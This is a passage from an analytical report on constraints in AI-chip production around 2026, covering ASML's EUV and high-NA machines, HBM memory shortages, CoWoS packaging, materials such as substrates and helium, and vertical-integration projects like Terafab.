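Patel predicted that even a very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would increase capacity by 30% in 2027, from about 65 machines in 2026, and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Together, the two increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, passing Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. ASML hasn't built those machines yet, and the 2026 figure is slightly below the 70 Patel expected.

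Demand has risen even faster. JPMorgan analysts said in September that ASML was looking for ways to make more than 110 machines in 2028, according to KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers were interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030.

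Chipmakers that fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more lithography machines than they need, so the true gap between supply and demand may be smaller. But by July they had ordered nearly all the machines ASML planned to make in 2027.

New machines are also faster than old ones. On the July call, transcribed in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Dassen said that shipping 30% more machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments. This implies that the average machine shipped in 2027 will be about 12% faster than the 2026 average. ASML will introduce a still faster model in small numbers in 2027, rated at 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, a gain of 13%.

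The table below redoes Patel's calculation with these figures. It starts with 275 machines at the beginning of 2026 and counts each one shipped in 2026 as equal to Patel's average machine. The rows with faster machines assume that every machine shipped from 2028 onward is the 260-wafer model. The last column leaves out machines shipped during 2030 because they would arrive too late to print many wafers that year.

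| Case | Machines by end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year, all machines | Gigawatts a year, only machines shipped by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate from March | 700 | 200 | 171 |
| ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there | 755 | 216 | 184 |
| Same, with faster new machines | 755 | 243 | 203 |
| Same, with 30% more machines again in 2029 and in 2030 | 864 | 282 | 215 |

ASML's expansion raises the ceiling modestly. Even with two more years of 30% growth, the machines in place by the end of 2029 could supply chips for about 215 gigawatts, a quarter more than the 171 that follow from Patel's original figures. Most of the machines that will print wafers in 2030 already exist or are in ASML's plans through 2028, so decisions made in 2027 or later can't change the total much.

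Upgrades to existing machines can help sooner. ASML says many of its upgrades are mainly software and take little machine time to install. If upgrades made the 275 older machines 20% faster, the ceiling would rise by about 16 gigawatts.

ASML will need more space to keep growing after 2028. It started building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8, 2026. If the first buildings take four years, as those at Zeiss's main site did, they will open in the second half of 2030.

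Patel's basic argument holds up better than the forecast of ASML's output. In March, Patel said ASML and Zeiss were expanding slowly partly because they didn't believe AI companies would need so many chips. ASML changed its mind within months, so that part of the limit was less firm than it looked. The time needed to make mirrors, install machines and build fabs around them has changed much less.

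A better chip design can still get more computing power out of the same machines. If an AI designed a chip that did twice as much work per wafer, the effect would be like doubling the world's 700 machines, which would take ASML more than six years at 110 a year.

### High-NA EUV

ASML already sells a more precise kind of EUV machine, called high-NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. A wider cone gives a sharper image:

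smallest line width ≈ *k* × wavelength / NA

Here *k* depends on the process and is about 0.32 for the finest EUV printing. Standard machines have an NA of 0.33 and can print lines about 13 nanometers wide, while high-NA machines have an NA of 0.55 and can print lines about 8 nanometers wide. Each feature can then be 0.6 times as wide and as long, so almost three times as many fit in the same area.

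High-NA machines could save EUV passes by printing a layer in one exposure where standard machines would need two or three. They have only just entered production. In July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using them for some of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors. Samsung plans to start in 2028 and TSMC around 2030, according to *ASML Holding NV*. When an analyst on ASML's July call mentioned TSMC's recent comments that the machines were too expensive, Fouquet replied that once they are mature, they will cost less per layer than repeated exposures on standard machines. This implies that they don't cost less yet.

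High-NA machines pose a further problem for AI accelerators because, with today's masks, they can print only half the area that a standard machine can in one exposure, about 430 square millimeters. A leading GPU die is almost twice that size, so designers would have to split it into smaller dies or join two exposures very accurately. ASML and TSMC are leading a group of companies that wants to introduce larger, 12-inch masks, but these won't arrive until the first half of the 2030s.

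High-NA machines also depend on Zeiss. Their projection optics have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons, compared with about 2 tons for the standard version. Zeiss checks the mirrors in a vacuum chamber with more than 150 tons of equipment. A quick switch to high-NA might therefore increase the pressure on Zeiss at first.

### Printing fine layers with older machines

A fab can print fine patterns without EUV by using immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A single exposure can print lines no narrower than about 40 nanometers. To print finer patterns, the fab splits one layer between several masks, a technique called multiple patterning.

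Immersion machines are easier to get than EUV machines. ASML expected to ship about 130 in 2026, twice as many as its standard EUV machines, and plans to rate the main models at 330 wafers an hour in 2027. The extra work around each exposure is a bigger problem than the supply of machines. If 20 EUV layers each became three immersion exposures, a chip would need 40 more masks. At one to two days per mask layer, that would add 40 to 80 days to a cycle time of about four months. Every exposure also has to line up with the others, so yield would probably fall.

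Fouquet said in July that memory makers were replacing multiple patterning with single EUV exposures to cut costs. Chinese companies, which can't buy EUV machines because of export controls, use multiple patterning to make 7-nanometer chips. TSMC's older 7-nanometer fabs could also add some AI computing power, though their chips would be slower and less efficient.

### China and new sources of light

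China is trying to build its own EUV machine. By 2025 its researchers reportedly had a prototype that produced EUV light, but it had not made working chips. Patel thinks China may have some EUV capability by the end of the decade.

The history of EUV gives a rough idea of how long the remaining work could take. Zeiss discussed the technology with ASML and chipmakers at a workshop in 1995. It had a prototype of the optics in 2010 and delivered the first set from series production in 2012. Phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2018. If China also took eight years to go from a prototype to products, it would reach that point in 2033. Chinese engineers already know which approach works, but they have to replace Zeiss, TRUMPF and thousands of smaller suppliers.

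Some start-ups want to replace the tin droplets or the whole machine. The American company xLight is developing a free-electron laser, in which magnets bend a beam of very fast electrons back and forth so that they give off EUV light. One laser could supply several of ASML's machines with stronger light. It would replace only the light source, so each machine would still need mirrors from Zeiss.

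Another American start-up, Substrate, is working on lithography with X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light. If it succeeded, chipmakers could avoid both ASML and Zeiss. After printing a fine test pattern, Substrate would still have to align dozens of layers to within a few nanometers, keep defects rare, expose wafers quickly for months on end, and then build enough machines to affect chip output. In 2025 both start-ups were aiming for commercial use around 2028. ASML took more than ten years to bring high-NA EUV into production, even though it already had customers, suppliers and a working EUV machine.

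## Memory, packaging, materials and transport

A processor die can't run a large AI model on its own. It can store a few hundred megabytes at most, while a leading model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, a package that connects the two, and a board that supplies power and data. In late 2026 memory and packaging are both in short supply, so a company that gets more processor dies may not get more accelerators.

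Ordinary memory has enough room for the model but is too slow. Suppose a chip holds 200 gigabytes of a model and must read all of it to produce each word of an answer. If the memory delivers 20 terabytes a second, each word takes 0.01 seconds. At half a terabyte a second, typical of a good server's ordinary memory, it takes 0.4 seconds, and the processor spends nearly all of that waiting. Real systems serve many users with each read and often need only part of the model, but they still depend on fast memory.

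### How memory makers build a stack

HBM is made of DRAM, the memory that computers use for data they are working on. The maker etches vertical holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper. After testing the dies, it grinds the wafer to about the thickness of a human hair or less and cuts it into separate dies. It then stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die that controls them, bonds the layers together and tests the stack at full speed and high temperature. The copper connections run straight down through the stack, which leaves room for many of them. A stack of HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, has 2,048 data connections, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module.

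One bad layer can ruin a whole memory stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of surviving, 92% of 8-high stacks will work, 89% of 12-high stacks and 85% of 16-high stacks. At 98% per layer, the figures fall to 85%, 78% and 72%. TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* warns that 16-high stacks bring higher risks of low yield and overheating. Nvidia's reported move to 8-high stacks for Rubin Ultra would therefore save more memory than the reduction in layers alone suggests.

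HBM also needs about three times as much silicon per byte as ordinary memory, according to an estimate by Jim Handy, an analyst at Objective Analysis, reported in Borecraft's *Taiwan semiconductor packaging revenue tracker* (2026). The copper connections and extra data circuits take up space on every die, and more dies fail because they have to be fast as well as free of defects. For example, if each bit takes up twice the area and only two-thirds as many bits survive manufacture and stacking, HBM needs three times the silicon.

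According to Borecraft, if HBM makes up 10% of memory output, it takes closer to 30% of the wafers. If a gigabyte of HBM uses three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, the exact share is 25%, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory. Some HBM base dies also use scarce capacity, because TSMC makes them on the same 3-nanometer process as AI processors.

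A memory stack takes roughly half a year to make, and a new product then has to pass the customer's tests. Samsung spent more than a year trying to win Nvidia's approval for its previous-generation 12-high stacks. Designers can make these tests easier to pass. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that Nvidia cut the memory speed it requires for Rubin by 13% so that more stacks would qualify. Each accelerator is then a little slower, but the same memory factories can supply stacks for more accelerators.

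### The memory shortage in late 2026

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron, control 95% of the world's memory supply, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* by the US think tank CSIS. CSIS cites estimates that data centers will use 50% to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026. Makers can still move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, but phones, computers, cars and the general-purpose processors in AI data centers need some of the ordinary memory that remains.

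SK Hynix told investors in October that customers had asked for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. The company expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Nexithon Technologies describes its output as effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation. Its signed long-term agreements with 14 customers cover a little over half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028.

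The signed contracts are the better evidence, because memory customers may inflate their requests, as buyers of EUV machines may, and SK Hynix benefits if customers expect a shortage. Investors are less confident than the company. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, notes that SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of too much capacity later.

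SK Hynix has the money to expand faster. Its operating profit in the third quarter was 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion), twice the minimum it plans to spend on capacity in all of 2026. The market research firm IDC (2026) says the shortage is partly deliberate, because the big producers have put profit ahead of volume. Their losses in 2023 help explain this caution.

A new memory fab also takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. Micron's two new fabs in Idaho won't open before 2027, and CSIS expects no relief from SK Hynix's new plants until at least late 2027. After opening, each fab has to raise its yield and get its stacks approved, so most of the extra HBM will probably arrive in 2028 or later. Intel's chief executive has also said there will be no relief until 2028. SK Hynix gives a later date because it assumes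 demand will keep growing faster than supply from the new fabs.

### How CoWoS packaging works

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also roughly the order of the work:

1. A fab makes the shared base, called an interposer. It contains wiring much finer than a circuit board can hold, and vertical connections that carry power and signals through it. The base can be a single piece of silicon or an organic layer with small pieces of silicon inside.
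2. A machine places tested processor dies and memory stacks on the base, lining up thousands of tiny solder bumps on each.
3. Heat melts the solder and joins the parts. Resin fills the gaps, so that the bumps don't crack when the package warms up and cools down.
4. Other machines grind the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections, add larger bumps and cut the wafer into separate modules.
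5. A packaging plant solders each module to a substrate, a small, dense circuit board, and attaches a lid to spread the heat.
6. Testers run the finished package at different temperatures, voltages and speeds.

A mistake late in this process wastes expensive parts. If a package with two processor dies and eight memory stacks fails and nobody can repair it, all ten are lost. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports a packaging yield above 98%. Reaching 98% with ten parts requires attaching each one correctly about 99.8% of the time, even if nothing else goes wrong. Poor yield therefore isn't the main cause of the packaging shortage, and an AI that eliminated every remaining failure would raise output by only about 2%.

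### Why bigger packages use up capacity

Packaging engineers measure the base in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimeters, the area of the largest die a standard lithography machine can print. The base of a Blackwell package covers about 3.3 reticles. In October, Wei said TSMC was producing five-reticle packages with very good yields and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions, according to 金融界's *AI需求致封测产能紧张，台积电拟上调CoWoS封装报价最高20%* (2026).

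A round wafer holds few large rectangles. The table below assumes square bases in a regular grid and ignores the width of the cuts.

| Size of base (reticles) | Bases on a 300 mm round wafer | Total area used (reticles) | Bases on a 310 mm square panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 16 | 53 | 25 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 16 |
| 9 | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| 14 | 2 | 28 | 4 |

Enlarging a package from 3.3 reticles to five cuts the number of packages per wafer by a quarter, although the total area they cover rises because the larger squares fit the wafer well. At nine and 14 reticles, much of the wafer goes to waste. A bigger package also takes longer to assemble because it holds more parts. A machine that places 1,000 parts an hour can fill 100 packages of ten parts in that time, but only 50 packages of 20.

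TSMC wants to solve the shape problem with CoPoS, which uses square panels instead of round wafers. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* that the company is speeding up this work. But panels need different machines, and a large thin panel bends more easily than a wafer, so CoPoS is unlikely to help much in 2027.

### How much packaging capacity exists

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. It declined to give a figure when an analyst asked in October 2025, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. All the numbers in this table are therefore estimates from analysts or suppliers.

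| Quantity | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2026 | About 130,000 wafers a month | Analysts |
| Capacity in 2027 | At least 200,000 wafers a month | Analysts and supply-chain sources |
| Capacity by 2028 | 260,000 wafers a month | Taiwanese press |
| Lead time for equipment, July 2026 | At least 7 to 9 months | Supply-chain sources |
| Lead time for equipment, October 2026 | 6 to 8 months, up from 3 to 6 | Supply-chain sources |

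The figures for 2026 and 2027 appear in IT之家's *曝台积电先进封装拟涨价最高20%，因AI需求急剧攀升、产能持续吃紧* (2026), which also gives the October lead time. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, calls the 2027 figure "market chatter" and gives the July lead time. The 2028 figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted digest of a Taiwanese report. The estimates agree, but this is weak confirmation because several articles may rely on the same few suppliers.

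If the estimates are right, wafer capacity will rise by about 54% in 2027, but the number of accelerators could rise much less. If every package grew from 3.3 reticles to five, the number of packages would rise by only about 15% (200/130 × 12/16 ≈ 1.15). Computing power would grow faster than that, because each package would contain more silicon.

Packaging capacity is still easier to add than wafer or memory capacity. The features are larger and the machines cheaper, so packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items together account for 10% to 20% of TSMC's 2026 investment budget. The machines have a lead time of six to nine months and take perhaps three more to install and adjust, so a new line in an existing building could start within about a year.

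TSMC is trying to shorten the lead time. Crews are building its new plants around the clock, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). Yet in July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide up its orders, and feared that the wait would delay deliveries.

### Intel and the outside packaging firms

Wei told investors in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting the growth of TSMC's customers. When an analyst asked about Intel's competing technology, EMIB-T, Wei welcomed it, because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and could sell more of them if another company packaged the chips.

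With EMIB, Intel embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate only where two chips meet, instead of putting one large base under all the chips. EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges. The bridges are small and fit well on a wafer, so large packages waste less silicon. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* describes Intel's plan for packages 120 by 120 millimeters from 2026, with up to 12 memory stacks and more than 20 bridges. By 2028 Intel wants to make them 120 by 180 millimeters, with more than 24 stacks.

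AsiaAI.FYI reports that Intel is offering EMIB-T for custom AI chips from companies such as Google and Amazon. Designers can't quickly switch a finished chip to it, because the positions of the bumps and the wiring between chips depend on the package. AI design agents could shorten the redesign, but the new package would still need tests with real memory stacks. EMIB also puts more of the difficult work into the substrate, which is also scarce.

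TSMC also sends work to specialist packaging firms. Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, says the CoWoS shortage has brought more orders to ASE of Taiwan, the leading firm of this kind. Amkor, an American company, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, are also gaining orders. According to a report from October 12 listed on a Chinese news page that carries 许's *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*, TSMC has given GlobalFoundries a $2 billion order for silicon interposers, which GlobalFoundries will make in the United States. These firms add capacity, but they can't supply the missing memory, and they buy many of the same machines and substrates as TSMC.

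### Substrates, photoresist, helium and testers

Some inputs cost little compared with an accelerator, but a shortage of them can still stop production. The supplier shares and most of the times in this table are approximate.

| Input | Main suppliers | Time needed to get more | Trouble in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron and a few others; Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film | About two years for a large expansion | Shortage of glass cloth |
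| Glass cloth for substrates | Nittobo of Japan makes most of the best grade | One to two years or more | Short supply in both years |
| Photoresist | Japanese companies make most of the advanced types | A year or more to approve a new supplier | Higher chemical prices expected in 2026 |
| Helium | The United States and Qatar produce most of it | Weeks to ship, years to build a new plant | Conflict in the Middle East in 2026 |
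| Testers | Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States | About six to nine months | Longer tests for AI chips |

A substrate has to stay flat while the package heats up and cools down. Silicon expands very little when heated, and most circuit board materials expand much more, so a large package can bend until its solder joints break. Manufacturers reduce the bending with a core of special glass cloth. Making the glass requires furnaces and long experience, and an impure batch can produce hollow fibers that later cause short circuits. Substrate makers can't simply use cheaper cloth, and larger packages need more of the special cloth. Kinsus's agreement with Nvidia illustrates the delay further along the supply chain, with nearly two years between the announcement and the added substrate capacity.

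Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. A fab adjusts its exposure and etching to one photoresist formula, so changing suppliers means repeating much of that work. Photoresist also spoils after some months, which limits how much a fab can store. In 2019 a bad batch at TSMC ruined tens of thousands of wafers. Japan tightened controls on photoresist exports to South Korea the same year, but South Korean fabs avoided a long shutdown.

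Fabs use helium to cool wafers and to find leaks, because it conducts heat well and doesn't react with anything. Most helium is a by-product of natural gas, so producers can't easily make more when chipmakers need it. Liquid helium boils away in its shipping containers, usually within a month or two, so shipping delays are expensive. In April 2026, during the conflict in the Middle East, TSMC said it bought helium and hydrogen from several regions and kept safety stocks. It expected no near-term disruption, but did expect higher prices for some chemicals and gases.

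Test machines can limit output even when no supplier has a problem. If a new accelerator takes 20 minutes to test instead of 10, the same machines can test only half as many. IT之家 reports that longer tests for AI chips are adding to the pressure on packaging and test capacity. An AI might shorten this step fairly soon by identifying tests that find the same faults and removing the duplicates. This risks letting more faulty chips reach data centers, where one failure can interrupt a training run on thousands of accelerators.

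### The journey of one accelerator

A Blackwell accelerator with processor dies from Arizona crosses several borders before it reaches a data center. TSMC exposes the wafers in Phoenix with machines from the Netherlands and photoresist that probably comes from Japan. The finished wafers fly to Taiwan for packaging with memory stacks from South Korea and substrates from Taiwan or Japan. After testing, the accelerator goes to a server factory in Taiwan, Mexico or the United States. The completed rack then goes to the data center, which may be a few hours' drive from the Phoenix fab.

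A full lot of 25 wafers weighs about three kilograms and is valuable enough to ship by air. If the accelerator's parts make three international flights in a row, and each takes four days including customs and handling, transport adds 12 days. Fabrication and packaging take four to six months, so instant transport would shorten the schedule by less than a tenth and wouldn't raise annual output.

A stoppage is much more serious, because it reduces throughput. Suppose an accelerator depends on ten plants or routes with no quick substitute, and each has a 2% chance a year of stopping for three months. At least one will stop in about 18% of years (1 − 0.98^10), and if there are no stocks, the industry will lose a quarter of that year's output. The real risks are unknown, and they are not independent, since an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could close many plants at once. But the example shows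 why a company might accept a slower route or a larger stock if it made a stoppage less likely.

Packaging chips in Arizona would remove one ocean crossing. TSMC plans two advanced packaging plants there, and a partner is already building its own, according to Roadshowing's summary of a TSMC call. Amkor, which has agreed to package TSMC's chips in Arizona, planned to begin production in early 2028. Memory stacks would have to cross the Pacific instead, unless SK Hynix or Micron had started making them in the United States. An American packaging plant would protect supply from a closure in Taiwan only if it also had its own sources of memory and substrates.

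### The scarcest part sets the output

An accelerator is useless if any essential part is missing. The number of complete accelerators is therefore the smallest of these ratios:

output = minimum of (supply of each part / number needed per accelerator)

Suppose the industry has these supplies in one month:

| Part | Supply | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 240,000 | 2 | 120,000 accelerators |
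| Memory stacks | 800,000 | 8 | 100,000 accelerators |
| Packaging slots | 110,000 | 1 | 110,000 accelerators |
| Substrates | 130,000 | 1 | 130,000 accelerators |

The industry can finish 100,000 accelerators, and doubling the supply of processor dies would not raise that number. If an AI redesigned the accelerator to work with six memory stacks instead of eight, there would be enough memory for 133,000, but packaging capacity would limit production to 110,000. The 25% saving in memory per accelerator would raise output by only 10%, unless the redesign also made the package smaller.

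The scarcest input to AI accelerators has changed several times. In 2023 TSMC could make more AI processor dies than it could package. It planned to double its CoWoS packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025, but in October 2024 it still expected demand to keep exceeding supply, TechPowerUp reported. By 2025 packaging and memory were together the main limits, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

In 2026 processor wafers became scarce too. TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity rose from about 130,000 wafers a month early in the year to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, according to a report cited by TrendForce, but demand grew faster. In September Chen described 3-nanometer wafers, 2-nanometer wafers and CoWoS as all in short supply. Chen (2026) reported in *AI hands foundries pricing power* that demand was also tightening the supply of networking and power-control chips, which often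 come from much older fabs.

Memory is probably the tightest of these constraints at the end of 2026. Customers have requested more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix can supply, and new fabs will do little to ease the shortage before 2028. CoWoS packaging capacity, by contrast, may grow by half in a year. If memory and packaging catch up with demand, EUV machines could become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, as Patel expects.

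These changes make it harder for an AI to design around a shortage. It has to predict which part will be scarce when the chip ships, a year or more after tape-out. A chip designed in 2023 to use less packaging but more memory would have reached the market just as memory was running short. Faster design would help because the designer could wait longer before choosing which part to use less of.

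## Vertical integration: what owning more of the chain changes

Making an AI accelerator takes a designer, a foundry, a memory maker, a packaging plant and many smaller suppliers. Each handover between them can add a contract to negotiate, a queue to wait in or information that one company withholds from another. Vertical integration means one organization owns several successive stages of production, which can remove these delays but doesn't make the fabrication steps themselves any faster.

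| What a company owns | Who owns it in late 2026 | Delays this can remove | Delays that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI; Anthropic is developing a chip | Waiting for another company's next chip | Everything after tape-out, including the queues for wafers, memory and packaging |
| Packaging | TSMC, Samsung, Intel and specialists such as ASE | The queue for packaging, and disputes over failed packages | Shortages of wafers, memory and substrates |
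| A fab | TSMC, Samsung and Intel; SpaceX and Tesla are building one | The queue for wafers, contract talks, and secrecy between designers and process engineers | Cycle time, the queue for machines, and learning to raise yield |
| Machines and materials | ASML, Zeiss and thousands of other specialists | The queue for machines | Years of development, and months to make each mirror |

### AI companies' own chips

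Most of the largest AI companies now design at least some of their own chips, including Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and OpenAI's Jalapeño. The TPU is tuned to the functions that matter most for building and running AI models, while Nvidia's GPUs are more general, according to The Standard's *SpaceX targets in house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply*.

The main benefit is better information. Google's chip designers can consult the people planning the models that a new chip will run. A company that designs its own chips can also let its AI study all of its circuit code and test records, which outside chip companies rarely share. It avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin too, but the savings don't shorten the wait for wafers. According to Patel, TSMC had already sold out when Google wanted more TPUs in 2025.

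In early July 2026, Anthropic was discussing a chip with a different foundry, Samsung, but had not committed to a design, according to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026). By August, it was co-designing a chip for running trained models, according to *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026).

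In October, *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026), a secondhand report on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, gave more details. Samsung would make the chip on SF2, its 2-nanometer process, and package it in South Korea. Broadcom would design and implement it. Each chip would draw up to 1,300 watts and use 192 or 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, the memory generation before Rubin's.

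The first run would be about 200,000 chips, a fifth of the number of TPUs that Google agreed to sell Anthropic, and would draw 260 megawatts in total. If each chip has one large die and a wafer yields 30 good dies, Samsung would need fewer than 7,000 wafers. By the end of 2026, TSMC should be able to start that many N2 wafers in a little over two days.

Samsung makes processors, memory and packages, so Anthropic could get all three scarce components from one supplier without owning a factory. But it would rely on a foundry that has made few large AI chips. If design began in August 2026 and took nine months, as OpenAI says Jalapeño's did, and volume shipments began a year after tape-out, as Rubin's did, the chip would still not ship in volume until around May 2028.

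### Packaging

Packaging is probably the easiest manufacturing stage for an AI company to add, because a packaging line is cheaper and quicker to set up than a fab. Owning more of the chain also makes failures easier to investigate. When a package with eight memory stacks doesn't work, the foundry, the memory maker and the packaging firm may disagree about whose part was at fault and who should pay. A company that owns all three stages can look for the defect without first settling that dispute.

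However, none of the AI companies in the table packages its own accelerators. Memory is also now scarcer than packaging, so a company that bought a packaging line would leave it idle unless it could also get more HBM.

### What a fab's owner can do

A company with its own fab decides which chips go first. It can also keep its queues short by leaving its machines idle more often, which a foundry with many customers has little reason to do. An AI developer might accept the idle time if it valued early chips highly enough. Running the machines 80% of the time instead of 95% would reduce output by 16%. For a $20 billion fab that lasts five years, that would waste about $640 million of the investment each year.

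Owning the fab also removes a barrier to sharing information. A foundry keeps its full recipes secret, and its customers are careful about what they reveal about their next products. If one company both designed and made a chip, an AI could compare the chip's layout with the defects on every wafer and the settings of every machine. It might then find that one wiring pattern fails whenever a particular etching tool runs slightly hot, which a separate foundry or designer could not easily see from its own records.

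But owning more of the chain doesn't by itself bring this knowledge together. In a 2024 interview, Patel said that process engineers often know nothing about the finished chip. One might know only how a certain acid etches a certain material at different temperatures and pressures. Jon Y, who runs the YouTube channel Asianometry, said in the same interview that experts pass on such skills much as a master teaches an apprentice. Someone would have to record that knowledge before an AI could use it.

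### Terafab's plan

The most ambitious attempt at integration is Terafab, a project of SpaceX and Tesla in Texas. SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, announced Terafab in March and complained that chipmakers were expanding too slowly to meet the companies' needs. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk had no background in chip production and a history of over-promising.

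Tesla is responsible for a research fab in Austin, which should cost about $3 billion and process a few thousand wafers a month. SpaceX is responsible for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says his TeraFab facilities will use Intel's 14A process technology*. The first phase of the volume factory, in Grimes County, will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). The finished site would have 100 million square feet (about 9 square kilometers) of space.

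SpaceX wants to make, package and test both processors and memory there. Chipmakers normally produce the two in different fabs because the processes differ, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* explains. One type of chip would go into Tesla's robots and self-driving cars, and a more powerful type into SpaceX's planned data centers in space. Only the second type would add much to the computing power available for developing AI.

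*Tesla and SpaceX to build Terafab chip complex in Austin* (Munnangi, 2026) reports that Musk has said there will be two fabs, each making a single chip design. This would simplify production, because engineers could tune every machine for one product and easily spot a defect that appeared in the same place on many dies. But a fab would have nothing else to make if its only design had a serious bug.

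### How much time one site could save

SpaceX argues that having every stage in one place will allow "fast, recursive improvements", according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). The Austin fab is due to make its own masks. Under Musk's plan, as described by 3DTested, engineers could make a chip, test it, revise the mask and try again without sending wafers elsewhere.

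The table below estimates how many weeks one such revision would take. The times for wafers, packaging and transport come from typical figures for advanced chips. The two weeks for agreeing on a change and the week saved on masks are guesses. The last column uses the 50-day cycle time that Rapidus has promised but not yet shown in volume production.

| Step | Separate companies | One site, busy fab | One site, short queues |
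|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the change | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Making masks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Processing wafers | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Transport | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Packaging and test | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 29 | 24 | 14 |

Bringing the stages together saves five weeks, or 17%. Shorter queues save another ten weeks, but a foundry's customer can get much of that saving by paying for priority lots if it needs only a few.

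Integration could help more by reducing the number of revisions. Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* suggests that design teams in an integracted company could test their ideas against manufacturing limits sooner. Avoiding one respin would save about half a year, compared with five weeks from shorter handovers. This is the best argument for Terafab, although nobody can test it until the fab is making chips.

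Some contract talks will also remain, because SpaceX and Tesla are separate companies. Tom's Hardware points out that both boards must approve joint work and check it for conflicts of interest. According to Electrek (2026), SpaceX told investors in May that it had agreed with Tesla only on a "general framework" and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project.

### Whose process will Terafab use?

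Terafab has no advanced process of its own. In April Musk said it would use Intel's 14A, the planned successor to Intel's current 18A process. Tom's Hardware infers that this means a license, but Musk didn't say so. Developing a process from scratch could take a decade, so a license would save a lot of time.

A company that licenses a manufacturing process still has to get it working on its own machines. GlobalFoundries, an experienced American foundry, licensed Samsung's 14-nanometer process in 2014, and its first clearly identifiable high-volume chips using that process came out in 2016. Rapidus licensed 2-nanometer technology from IBM and has since run into delays.

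Intel was still developing 14A in the spring. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *Intel Joins Elon Musk's Fab Project* estimated the yield of 18A at about 65% for a laptop processor. Larger chips would have lower yields. If the laptop dies measure one square centimeter and defects land at random, a die of four square centimeters would have a yield of 18%, and one of eight square centimeters only 3%. Spare circuits would make many of the faulty dies usable, but a new fab might still have to raise its yield a lot before it could make large AI chips at a reasonable cost.

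Terafab has begun to hire people who know how to do this. Its foundry manager ran fabs in Arizona during 18 years at Intel, according to *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026). Hiring can make a big difference. Jon Y described how Liang Mong Song, a leading TSMC researcher, moved to Samsung and recruited former colleagues, after which Samsung won a large part of Apple's business from TSMC. Liang later joined SMIC, which also caught up rapidly. But Samsung and SMIC already had working fabs and experienced staff, and Terafab has to build both. Memory is another gap, and Andrew Lu, an analyst quoted by techsoda in *Terafab Partnership*, expects Terafab to need a license from the South Korean memory makers.

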